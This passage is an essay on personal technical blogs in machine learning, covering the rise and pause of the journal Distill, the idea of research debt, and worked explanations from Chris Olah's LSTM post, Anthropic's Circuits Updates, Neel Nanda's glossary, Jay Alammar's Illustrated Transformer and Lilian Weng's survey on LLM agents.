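# Personal Technical Blogs as a Place to Explain Machine Learning and Interpretability

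## Why explanations appear on blogs, and why the journal Distill stopped

A personal technical blog is a website on which one person publishes technical writing under their own name and editorial control. In machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, three of the best known are Chris Olah's colah.github.io, Lilian Weng's Lil'Log and Jay Alammar's illustrated posts. Most of their posts aim to explain known results clearly rather than report new ones. Olah's writing also led into mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a trained neural network from its weights (the numbers fixed during training) and its activations (the numbers the network computes for a given input). Between 2016 and 2021, the online journal Distill, which Olah co-founded, tried to give this kind of writing academic standing. Its editors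 eventually recommended that most authors publish on their own websites instead.

### How researchers publish machine learning

A researcher with a new result usually writes a conference paper. The conference sets a deadline, sends each submission to independent experts for peer review, and accepts or rejects it on their advice. Journals also use peer review, generally without a fixed deadline. Many authors also post the paper as a preprint, before or without peer review, on arXiv, a free online repository. Moderators vet the papers, as the technology news site 404 Media explains, but do not peer-review them.

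Informal review and self-publication also matter for blogs. In informal review, an author asks chosen people, usually colleagues, to comment on a draft, but they can't reject it. Self-publication means putting work online without needing a journal or conference to accept it. A blog post is the clearest example, but a preprint also counts.

Blog posts have long had a place in machine learning. In *Distill*, a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, Mohamed and King (2017) listed them alongside journals, conferences, surveys, videos and podcasts as ways in which researchers in the field communicate. But academic credit (citations, jobs and grants) goes mainly to papers that report something new, which exposition by definition does not. The PDF format adds to the problem because it cannot hold interactive diagrams. On Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and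 Vivid*, the journal's editors complained of "proxy papers", conventional papers that researchers wrap around unconventional work so that it will earn credit, which multiplies the effort.

Some original research faces the same obstacle. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about writing for Distill, Greydanus (2020) noted that it can be difficult to publish a deep learning paper without a table showing that its method beats the previous best. Studies of what a network is doing and why, including interpretability research, often have no such table.

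### Research debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) makes the fullest argument that this arrangement harms the field. Research debt is their term for the burden on a field when researchers publish results faster than they explain them. They compare it to technical debt in programming, where a shortcut saves time now but creates more work later. They picture a newcomer climbing a mountain of earlier work to add a stone at the top. People take the difficulty of the climb as a sign of how much the field has achieved, but Olah and Carter think much of it is avoidable because better explanations could serve as a staircase.

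The essay distinguishes four kinds of debt. Important ideas may have no good explanation. Ideas may stay in the rough form in which someone first had them. A field may get stuck with its first notation even when that notation is bad. The fourth kind is noise, which means there are more papers than anyone can filter, and Olah and Carter think this is the main way experts experience the debt.

They use the term interpretive labour for the energy it takes to get an idea from one head into another. Either the explainer or the reader can supply more of it. Suppose that each of N researchers spends effort *a* explaining their own idea and effort *b* understanding each of the others. Each person's total effort is then roughly *a* + *bN*. As the field grows, the effort of explaining stays fixed but the effort of understanding rises. At some size people cannot keep up, so they specialise more narrowly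 and the field fragments.

A hypothetical example shows why the debt persists. Suppose 51 researchers each spend 10 hours writing up an idea and 2 hours reading each colleague's write-up, for a total of 110 hours per person. If everyone spent 40 hours writing and this cut the reading time to 1 hour per write-up, the total would fall to 90. But a researcher who makes the change alone spends 30 extra hours and saves none, while the other 50 save an hour each. This fits Olah and Carter's diagnosis. They think the main problem is that good researchers do not find it worthwhile to divert energy from getting results, though they accept that some researchers want their work to look difficult.

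A popular blog post can save readers even more time relative to the time spent writing it. Olah's average post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total. At that readership, saving each reader four seconds would make up for 100 hours of writing.

Olah and Carter give a separate argument that explaining is research. They say a good explanation often transforms the idea by finding a better abstraction, notation or picture, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. So a field cannot leave the job to non-experts or to a single textbook author, who would have too many ideas to cover to rework each one from scratch.

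The essay draws on personal experience and does not measure how much a good explanation lowers *b*. In at least one case, though, explaining an idea turned up something new. Gabriel Goh wrote a Distill article on momentum, a technique that speeds up training by carrying part of each step over into the next. *Distill Update 2018* (Distill's editors, 2018) reports that building the interactive diagram showed Goh where his thinking was incomplete, because momentum changed the mathematics of the problem in ways he had not expected. One case does not show that exposition usually leads to new insights, but it suggests that exposition can do more than polish existing ideas.

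### Distill, from launch to criticism

Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, launched Distill on 20 March 2017. Olah stopped writing deep learning articles for his own blog to co-edit it. In *Distill*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) named as collaborators OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, a research organisation tied to the start-up investor Y Combinator. They described Distill as a journal, a set of prizes and tools for making interactive articles.

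The journal was meant to look conventional to hiring committees while offering readers an unconventional format. It had a serial number and appeared in Google Scholar. Nielsen (2017) pointed out in *Distill*, Y Combinator's announcement of the journal, that this would help authors get academic credit. The articles let readers work with a model directly. In one, readers could adjust the settings of t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data on a flat page, and watch the picture change. Another let them feed handwriting to a neural network and see its activations as it ran.

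Distill's guidelines for authors warned that an outstanding article often takes 100 or more hours to write and illustrate. Greydanus estimated that his article took about twice as long as a conference paper, both from first idea to final draft and in review. He deleted his draft and started again a couple of times. He pictured his reader as a smart undergraduate, whereas for a conference paper he pictured one of his professors.

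Distill reviewed articles on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The editors made each article's discussion public when they published it, and readers could continue to raise objections afterwards. Distill's reviewer worksheet listed "better or different explanations" among important research contributions, which made the main claim of *Research Debt* part of the journal's rules. It also included scores for how well an article supported its claims and how easily someone else could replicate its results.

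The prizes went less well. On its prize page, Distill promised awards of about $10,000 each from a $125,000 fund, open to work published anywhere. Olah, DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI contributed to the fund, as Brockman and Karpathy (2017) announced in *Distill*. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, made a $25,000 grant and gave as one reason that such work is "often not institutionally supported" (*Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*). By August 2018 the organisers had received 59 submissions but had not chosen a winner. Several entries were lecture series many hours long, and the organisers had not worked out how to judge them.

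At that point the journal had published 12 papers. The editors reported over a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, which would have put Distill in the top 2% of indexed journals. They admitted that the comparison favored Distill, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to papers that people cite.

Distill's few articles also came from a small group of authors. In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?*, an article on the publishing industry blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Anderson (2018) counted 26 author credits across Distill's first ten pieces. Google employees held 21 of them, and current or future editors of the journal held 12. Google also owned the web domain, though Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organisation. Anderson was tempted to dismiss Distill as "a corporate vanity journal" but found its open review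 interesting.

Downes, a writer on education and technology, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen is largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, and that people already took Distill seriously. That may be so, but it does not answer the point about conflicts of interest. Anderson's figures count credits rather than people, so Olah alone accounts for six of the 12. They show that a few people wrote much of the journal, but not that weak articles got in.

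The editors acknowledged the problem. Few people combined research ability with an interest in this sort of writing, and those few tended to know each other. In 2018 the editors set out a procedure for bringing in an outside "acting editor" whenever one of them had a conflict of interest. That year they also dropped their formal policy of mentoring authors, which had been taking 20 to 80 hours per article.

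### Why the editors stopped

Three years later, Distill's editorial team paused the journal anyway. *Distill Hiatus* (2021) announced on 2 July 2021 that the pause would last one year and might become indefinite, which it did. Greydanus, who had recommended writing for the journal the year before, helped draft the notice.

Distill's editors no longer believed its founding theory, that a journal's name would make institutions treat unusual work as real publication. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones were unmoved even when a journal had published the work. The editors also now thought that authors were held back mainly by the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill these articles require, rather than by the lack of a venue. Both judgements are impressions from years of trying, and the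 editors offered no figures on hiring or promotion. But the judgements are unlikely to be self-serving, because they contradict the premise of the editors' own project.

Running a journal also got in the way of the work Distill's editors valued most, which was helping authors. As volunteers with regular jobs, they had spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles, improving diagrams and prose. They then had to accept or reject the work of authors they had championed, which both sides found difficult. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which was fair given the hours but would have compromised the editors' independence and fed the complaint that they published themselves. The team had already held back several editors' articles that they thought readers would value, purely because of how publishing them would look.

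Several of Distill's volunteers burned out, which the editors blamed on unsustainable standards and conflicting goals. Reviews also became as slow as an ordinary journal's. The editors worried that a half-hearted Distill might discourage someone else from starting a better journal.

### The forecast of self-publication

The editors expected most articles of this type to be self-published, either on one-off websites or on some future "Distill Arxiv". They noted that a one-off site belongs to no single author or institution, so it avoids a drawback of personal blogs, where the owner tends to get most of the credit.

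The editors acknowledged that peer review has several benefits. It can guard against misinformation and irreproducible results, and spare readers papers that are not worth their time. It gives feedback to junior researchers who may have no other source of it, and pushes rival groups to engage with each other's criticism. It may also make judgements fairer when reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. But the editors doubted that journals deliver these benefits well enough to justify the burden. They argued that thousands of papers have an audience of the same few researchers who would be asked to review them, and that it is unclear how many errors reviewers catch.

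The editors preferred informal review for most work, because the author has every reason to organise it quickly and the reader is trying to help someone they know. But because it relies on personal connections, an author who knows nobody suitable gets no review at all, and friends may go easy on a draft. The editors thought a central, journal-like body should keep a role in a few cases, such as papers about COVID, where the public has a strong interest in avoiding misinformation. They wanted reviewers to concentrate on controversial and important papers.

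If they were right about the bottleneck, though, self-publication does not remove it. Distill's editors attributed the journal's value to its mentoring, its free article template, the encouragement it gave authors, and the excellent articles that people involved in it wrote. A blogger can still use the template, but must still put in the 100 hours, without an editor to put in another 50. The credit problem also outlasted the journal, although the conference ICLR later opened a track for blog posts.

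The editors saw arXiv as the model for the future, but it has since become less open to exposition. Its 2025 notice, *Attention Authors*, requires review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. Language models had made such articles easy to produce, and arXiv was receiving hundreds a month. In October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter, in every field, to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap after monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363. Avasthi (2026) criticized both rules, objecting that champions of open science were accidentally building journals. The earlier rule matters more than the cap for someone who wants to survey existing work in machine learning, because they must now either get the survey accepted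 by a journal or conference or put it on their own website.

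## Chris Olah's blog and the interpretability writing that followed it

Olah wrote about deep learning on colah.github.io for about three years before he left it for Distill. One of his best-known posts, *Understanding LSTM Networks* (Olah, 2015), explains a type of neural network that he said was then behind nearly all the striking results in areas such as speech recognition and translation.

### How the LSTM post teaches

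Olah starts with the problem of long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and pass information from each step to the next, so they should be able to use earlier words to predict later ones. This works for "the clouds are in the sky", where the clue to the last word is close by. But to finish "I grew up in France… I speak fluent French", the network needs "France", which may be much further back. A recurrent network can carry information that far in theory, but in practice it does not seem to learn to. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to solve this problem.

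Olah explains how to read the diagrams before he explains the design. He shows one step of an ordinary recurrent network, with a single learned layer, and then one step of an LSTM, with four, and tells readers not to worry about the details yet. In his notation, each line carries a list of numbers. A yellow box is a learned layer, and a pink circle is simple arithmetic on each number separately. Merging lines mean that two lists are joined, and a forking line means that a list is copied.

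He first explains the cell state, a list of numbers that runs through the whole sequence with only minor changes. He compares it to a conveyor belt. Gates control the changes. A gate is a learned layer whose outputs lie between 0, which lets nothing through, and 1, which lets everything through. The network calculates these values from the current input and its own previous output.

Olah then adds one gate at a time. The forget gate, *f*, sets how much of the old cell state to keep. The input gate, *i*, sets how much of a new candidate value, *C̃*, to add. Together they give the central equation, in which *t* is the current step:

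*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *C̃*ₜ

Suppose one number in the old state is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.4. The network keeps 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which replaces what the forget gate removed, so the new value is still 2. If the forget gate stayed at 1 and the input gate at 0, the 2 would pass unchanged through any number of steps, which is how an LSTM can retain "France". If the forget gate stayed at 0.9 and the network added nothing, the 2 would shrink to about 0.24 after 20 steps.

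Finally, the output gate sets how much of the state the network passes on at this step. The network first squeezes the state into the range from −1 to 1 with a function called tanh, which turns 2.0 into about 0.96. An output gate of 0.5 would then pass on about 0.48.

Olah explains every gate with the same example, a network that predicts the next word. The network might store the gender of the current subject so that it can produce the right pronoun. When a new subject appears, the forget gate clears the old gender and the input gate lets in the new one. The output gate might pass on whether the subject is singular or plural, in case a verb comes next.

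Olah leaves the LSTM variants until the end, when each is a small change to a diagram the reader already knows. One variant ties the forget and input gates together, so that the network adds new information only where it forgets old information. In the example above, if the forget gate were 0.9, the input gate would have to be 0.1, and the new state would be 1.84.

Olah says little about training in the post. He refers readers to two works from the 1990s for why ordinary recurrent networks struggle with distant information, and he does not explain how an LSTM learns its gate settings. Leaving this out seems reasonable for an introduction, even though someone could finish the post able to work through a step by hand and still not know why training succeeds.

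Olah also had informal review of a quality few bloggers could arrange. He thanks colleagues at Google, including Oriol Vinyals and Ilya Sutskever, for feedback. Kyunghyun Cho, whose paper had introduced one of the variants, corresponded with him about the diagrams. Olah had already practised the explanation on the participants of two seminar series.

### A way of thinking about networks

Other posts on the blog are less like tutorials. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), Olah pictures the layers of a network as stretching and bending the space in which the data lie, until a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate the categories. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies which properties survive this kind of stretching.

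Olah's main example is a disc of red points surrounded by a ring of blue points. He argues that a network cannot separate the colours if no layer has more than two units, however many layers it has. Stretching a flat sheet never gets the disc out of the ring, and squashing the sheet onto a line mixes the colours. A third unit solves the problem because the network can lift the disc out of the plane. The proof covers layers that use tanh and similar functions, but not ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can therefore fold space.

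Much of the rest of the post is speculation, and some of the ideas did not work. Olah proposed a new type of final layer that classifies each example by its nearest neighbours. The networks he trained with it to recognise handwritten digits got 4 to 5% wrong, compared with about 1% for his standard networks. He called the post an experiment in doing research openly and invited readers to correct errors through GitHub.

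Eleven years later, Olah was lukewarm about the approach. *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025) builds on his post, and in a discussion of that essay on the forum Hacker News, he wrote that he had tried hard to understand networks through topology but had not made much progress. He had done better with the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, and with circuits, which are networks of connected concepts.

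### Readers, courses and citations

In his farewell post of March 2017, Olah (2017) reported that his articles had been read more than two million times and that universities around the world used some of them in courses. The read count is good evidence of reach, but it covers the whole blog and includes people who gave up after a paragraph as well as those who worked through every diagram.

Course use is better evidence of quality, because a teacher has to choose the material. The files for Stanford's course CS379C include a full copy of Olah's *Understanding LSTM Networks*, which had 308 comments when it was copied. The notes for a machine learning course at Northeastern University include another copy. These copies confirm Olah's report for two universities, though they don't show how heavily either course relied on the post.

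Citations are harder to judge. The online catalogue ML Anthology provides a ready-made reference for Olah's LSTM post, labelled "Blog post", which makes the post easy to cite but doesn't show how many authors have cited it. None of these measures shows whether people understood LSTMs better after reading Olah's post than they would have after reading the original paper.

Some evidence suggests that the blog influenced research as well as teaching. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often compare their work to reverse-engineering a computer program. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), who trace the history of the field's terminology in *Mechanistic?*, think this central analogy builds on comparisons between neural networks and code that Olah made on his blog in 2015.

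### What the blog cost its author

Most of the articles took Olah between 50 and 200 hours. Their success added to the pressure, because he felt every new post had to be as good as the earlier ones. He could no longer publish a passing thought without a huge amount of effort.

He also doubted that the work counted as research. He thought his main contribution was that he could draw as well as understand machine learning, and he found it hard not to see explaining other people's discoveries as secondary. About a year before he left the blog, he began to worry that he was not doing his best work. The idea of research debt was his answer to these doubts. He found that other people who wrote explanations felt the same way. Good jobs existed for them, but outsiders could not see how to get one, so he considered writing explanations a big gamble as a career.

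Olah also thought personal blogs were bad for collaboration because the owner gets most of the credit. He thought organisations' blogs were bad for it too, because they exclude outside collaborators and often play down the individuals who did the work.

The last drawback was more personal. Olah had strong views on animal welfare, and he had once dropped out of university to support an accused terrorist. He might have liked to write about both, but he felt that doing so would abuse the attention deep learning researchers had given him.

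Olah published this account on the day Distill launched, to explain why he was moving there, so he had some reason to emphasize problems that a journal might solve. Distill gave co-authors a neutral place to publish, but it did not reduce the hours that writing took.

### From Distill to a company website

Between March 2020 and April 2021, Olah and other researchers at OpenAI published the Circuits articles on Distill. They studied networks that classify images and looked for circuits, small groups of connected neurons that do a recognisable job, such as detecting curves. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer and were attracting increasing scepticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the articles "blogposts", although Distill was a journal.

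Several of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic, where they started the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), one of its earliest articles, applied the same approach to transformers, the design behind modern language models, though only to tiny ones with at most two layers. Its main finding was "induction heads", components that continue repeated patterns. If "B" followed "A" earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "A" and makes the model more likely to predict "B". These heads developed only in the two-layer models, because they need the output of a component in an earlier layer.

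The Thread looks a little like Olah's old blog, but it belongs to a company team. The 2021 article has 25 authors, all at Anthropic. It marks the core contributors and lists who did what, so it credits individuals more clearly than Olah thought organisations' blogs usually did. His other objection still applies, since outsiders cannot simply decide to publish there.

Anthropic separates papers from informal updates. It calls a piece a paper based on how finished the work is, since no journal or conference has to approve it. The informal updates go back at least to *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023). By January 2024, the team was asking readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing preliminary experiments "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". It warned that it would probably never write papers about some of them.

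The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* shows what this format allows. The team described trying to explain very small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They found patterns that looked meaningful, but no clear sign that these were the networks' real building blocks. Such an inconclusive result would be hard to publish as a paper. The issue also recommended a training technique called "ghost grads", but the team later changed its mind. A notice above the original text now directs readers to a later update, so they can see both the mistake and the correction. Another section gathered recent comments on one of the team's papers, because readers might otherwise miss comments made long after publication.

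Anthropic still worked this way in 2026. The June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026) again included the request about lab meetings and named a colleague who had edited the piece. It described a way to summarise what a model represents over a whole turn of a conversation instead of word by word. The new summaries were worse at picking out a particular turn from ten (74% against 95% for the old method), but an AI judge preferred them as descriptions 77% of the time. In August, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) appeared as a full article, with affiliations and an address for correspondence. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) repeated the request about lab meetings in *Circuits Updates* and introduced an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations.

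Labels like these help readers only if authors apply them sensibly, and an author can attach an informal label to a very large claim. Cammarata presents *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on a website of the interpretability company Goodfire, as an "informal research essay" and a working hypothesis. He argues that much of the field, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition, the theory that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. If he is right, researchers have spent years untangling networks that they could have studied directly. Readers can learn from the label how confident he is, but they still need someone to check the work.

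### Neel Nanda's glossary

Neel Nanda, a main author of the 2021 Anthropic article, wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) alone. He thought the field's papers were fairly well written, but its jargon was scattered across them and they did not introduce the subject as a whole. He wanted to "resolve some research debt" and provide a standard reference. The glossary explains the field, while the Thread mainly reports new research.

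Nanda is open about how unsettled the vocabulary is. He calls a "feature" a fuzzy idea best explained by examples, such as "this text is Python code" or "this part of the image contains a curve". He also describes the hypothesis that all networks build their abilities from a limited family of circuits, and says it is probably false. A committee would probably have cut such opinions, but they show a newcomer which ideas an experienced researcher takes seriously.

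The disadvantage is that one person's view of the field can become the standard one. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to Nanda's treatment of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a network's internal activity and watches how the output changes. Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, though two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but not the 2022 paper.

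A glossary can also go out of date quickly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from the ambitious reverse-engineering his glossary describes to problems with more direct safety benefits. Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

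### The complaint about neglected work

The misplaced credit for activation patching is a small example of a wider complaint. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that separately studied how language models work internally. The older one, in natural language processing (NLP), had published such studies since at least 2016. It had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a dedicated track at ACL, the field's main conference, from 2020.

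The mechanistic interpretability community began by studying image models and turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they feared that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because it might help others build dangerous systems.

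When the newcomers started to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper did not address about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Probing means training a simple model on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. NLP researchers had already learned that probing can mislead. Without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Anyone who skipped this literature risked repeating its mistakes as well as failing to credit it.

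Saphra and Wiegreffe rely mostly on posts by frustrated researchers and do not count how many citations are missing. Both had also published in the older tradition. But they name specific precedents that anyone can look up, so the complaint seems largely fair.

It is less clear how much blogging is to blame. Bloggers choose their own reviewers, and an author who knows nobody in NLP is unlikely to choose a reviewer who does. A conference might have assigned a reviewer who asked for the missing references. Many NLP researchers also did not know that the other community existed, and members of that community may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

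On the other hand, Belinkov was criticising a paper, and Saphra and Wiegreffe place the clash after the community had begun publishing at conferences. Self-published work can also cite earlier research, and Elhage and colleagues included a section on related work. Peer-reviewed machine learning papers had a similar gap. Saphra's earlier analysis of ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, found that more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. People who came to language models from machine learning could easily have missed the NLP literature wherever they published. Blogging removed one chance to catch the omission, but the newcomers' backgrounds and social circles probably mattered more.

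Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the newcomers' approach was novel in computer vision, and that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single components by explaining how pairs interact. They also credit the community with much of interpretability's popularity.

The two groups have since moved closer together. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel in 2023, and ICML hosted a workshop on the subject in 2024. But these researchers mostly chose general machine learning conferences over specialist NLP venues, where reviewers are most likely to know the older work. Nanda conceded this at the 2023 panel. An ACL policy on preprints, which has since changed, had helped discourage people from submitting to those venues.

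*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. Its many authors include Nanda and researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research, Harvard and MIT. Leading members of the community were now willing to submit their agenda to peer review, although again at a general machine learning venue. They still self-publish as well. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey referred readers to a LessWrong post for the full account of their new tool.

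## Jay Alammar's illustrated tutorials and Lilian Weng's literature surveys

Jay Alammar and Lilian Weng both explain other people's research. Alammar usually breaks down a single mechanism in a long series of drawings, while Weng usually organizes dozens of papers on a topic. A tutorial can leave readers with a false picture of how something works, and a survey can mislead them by leaving out papers, even if every sentence is correct.

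### From a black box to matrices

Alammar's best-known post is *The Illustrated Transformer* (Alammar, 2018). It explains the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* had introduced a year earlier.

Alammar first draws the transformer as a single box that takes a sentence in one language and outputs its translation. He then opens the box to show a stack of six encoders, which process the original sentence, and a stack of six decoders, which produce the translation. Each encoder has two parts. Self-attention lets the network use other words in the sentence while processing one of them, and a small ordinary network then handles each word separately. He turns each word into a vector, in this case a list of 512 numbers, only after explaining these components.

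Alammar explains the need for self-attention with the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". A person knows at once that "it" means the animal. Self-attention lets a network make this connection by mixing some of its representation of "animal" into its representation of "it".

The network multiplies each word's vector by three matrices that it learned in training. This gives every word three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information relevant to a word, the key is what queries are matched against, and the value is the information the word contributes. Alammar calls these useful abstractions and, instead of defining them in advance, tells readers that their roles will become clear from the calculation.

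His example has two words, "Thinking" and "Machines", and follows the first. The network scores each word by multiplying the query for "Thinking" by that word's key, number by number, and adding up the results. The scores are 112 for "Thinking" itself and 96 for "Machines". The network divides both by 8, the square root of 64, to get 14 and 12. A function called softmax then turns these into positive weights that add up to 1:

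*e*¹⁴ / (*e*¹⁴ + *e*¹²) ≈ 0.88 and *e*¹² / (*e*¹⁴ + *e*¹²) ≈ 0.12

The output for "Thinking" is 0.88 times the value vector for "Thinking" plus 0.12 times the value vector for "Machines". If the first numbers in those two vectors were 1 and 5, the first number in the output would be 0.88 + 0.60 = 1.48.

Alammar says only that dividing by 8 makes training more stable, but readers can work out why from his numbers. Without the division, the gap between the scores would be 16 instead of 2, and the weight on "Machines", the second word, would fall to about 0.0000001, so the network would in effect ignore it. Small changes to the scores would then barely change the output, so the gradients used to adjust them in training would be very small.

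Next, Alammar stacks the word vectors as the rows of a matrix, so that a computer can process all the words at once. The whole calculation now fits on one line, where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, the raised T swaps rows and columns, and *d*ₖ is 64:

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

Like Olah in his LSTM post, Alammar gives the formula after the reader has followed each operation in it. The last step is to repeat the calculation eight times, with a different set of matrices for each "head". In his example, one head connects "it" mainly with "the animal" and another connects it with "tired". The network joins the eight outputs into a list of 512 numbers and multiplies it by one more matrix to produce a vector of the size the next layer requires.

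### Sixty-five points and thirteen translations

The post drew little discussion on forums at first. The Hacker News thread that Alammar links to has 65 points and four comments, and the Reddit thread has 29 points and three comments. He also links to 13 translations in ten languages and reports that courses at Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon have featured the post. The online study guide *Primers • Transformers* lists the post alongside one of Weng's surveys.

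By December 2025, Alammar had expanded *The Illustrated Transformer* into a chapter of *Hands-On Large Language Models*, a book he wrote with Maarten Grootendorst. The chapter covers changes to the transformer design since 2017. He had also helped make a free short course that updates the post with animations. The original post stayed online, and in *The Illustrated Transformer* (2025), a Hacker News discussion from that month, one reader called it the first and still the best. Another complained about the number of transformer tutorials, often written by people who had felt a spark of enlightenment while "remaining deeply confused".

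### Simplifications and mistakes

Alammar wrote that he had never come across self-attention before he read "Attention Is All You Need." This probably helped him notice what a newcomer wouldn't know, but it also meant that he needed someone to check his understanding. He sent drafts of "The Illustrated Transformer" to the people best placed to do that, and six of the paper's eight authors gave him feedback.

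He also warned readers that he would "oversimplify things a bit", so a difference between the post and the paper isn't automatically a mistake. It seems fair to judge the post by whether readers who go on to study the subject have to unlearn any of what Alammar wrote.

The one discrepancy that Alammar marks as a correction is nearly harmless. Self-attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the transformer adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position. The pattern comes from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. Alammar drew all the sines first and then all the cosines, whereas the paper alternates them. For a vector of four numbers, the paper's formula gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.01 and 1.00 at position 1, while Alammar's order gives 0.84, 0.01, 0.54 and 1.00. He added a note and a second figure in July 2020, two years after publishing the post.

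The order hardly matters, because the network learns all the weights that use these numbers and can learn them equally well either way. Alammar had also copied the order from Tensor2Tensor, the software that the paper's authors released with it. That may be why six of them saw nothing wrong.

His account of training contains a more misleading shortcut. The network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training has to measure how far these are from the correct probabilities, which are 1 for the right word and 0 for the rest. Alammar writes that "we simply subtract one from the other", then refers readers to cross-entropy, the measure researchers normally use. Suppose the vocabulary has six words, and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.16. Subtracting the correct probabilities leaves −0.8 for the right word and +0.16 for each of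 the other five. These differences always add up to zero, so subtraction alone can't measure the error. Cross-entropy takes the negative logarithm of the right word's probability. This is 1.61 here and would fall to 0.11 if that probability rose to 0.9.

Subtraction does still play a part in training, which adjusts the network based on how the cross-entropy would change if each of the final scores changed slightly. For each word, that rate of change is the predicted probability minus the correct one. Alammar's shortcut is therefore close to how the network is adjusted, though it misstates how the error is measured, and a careful reader can find the difference by following his pointer to cross-entropy.

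Alammar's explanation is weaker on long sentences. He says the sine and cosine pattern has the advantage of letting the network handle sentences longer than any it saw in training. *Attention Is All You Need* says only that the pattern "may allow" this. Press, Smith and Lewis tested the idea in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) by training language models on passages of a fixed length and then giving them longer ones. Models that used the sine and cosine pattern made worse predictions after only a few dozen extra tokens (words or parts of words). A different method, which lowers the score between two words according to how far apart they are, worked better. A model trained this way on 1,024 tokens did as well on 2,048 as a sine and cosine model trained on the full 2,048.

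Alammar could not have known this in 2018, but he could have kept the word "may". Omitting it was an error rather than a simplification, since keeping it had no drawback and a reader who believed the claim would later have to unlearn it. The claim was still in the post in 2024, without a note.

Alammar's post also says that a word will "clearly" give the highest weight to itself. Nothing in the calculation ensures this, because queries and keys come from different matrices, and his drawing of "it" attending mostly to "the animal" is a counterexample. A careful reader could catch the error from the post alone, though six experts apparently missed it.

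None of these slips affects the central calculation, which is correct and is what most people come to the post to learn. They occur where Alammar covers something briefly without working through it in numbers. Expert reviewers may also not be very good at catching such slips, because they already know what the author must have meant.

### How Weng builds a survey

Weng began Lil'Log in 2017 and still introduces it as her learning notes. In *The power of continuous learning* (2022), a profile OpenAI published while she worked there, she recalled having read so many papers that she could no longer keep them organised. She also thought the best way to learn something was to make sure she could teach it correctly and clearly. Many of the notes now take more than half an hour to read.

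Weng's *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents* (June 2023) is a good example of her method. An agent here is a system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. Demonstrations such as AutoGPT had attracted a lot of attention that spring, and papers on agents were appearing every few weeks. Weng sorted the papers with a simple scheme in which the LLM acts as the agent's brain, aided by planning, memory and tool use.

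She then divides each part by the problem it has to solve. Under planning, for example, she asks how an agent can break a large task into small ones. One method is to tell the model to think step by step. Another is to have it generate several possible next steps and search among them. A third is to translate the problem into a formal language and give it to a traditional planning program. In Weng's order, the papers behind these methods read like competing answers to one question, though they were not written as responses to each other.

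In the section on memory, Weng draws a looser comparison with people. She matches short-term memory to the text a model can take in at once, and long-term memory to an external store it can search. She calls the mapping rough, and it is useful mainly for remembering where each technique belongs.

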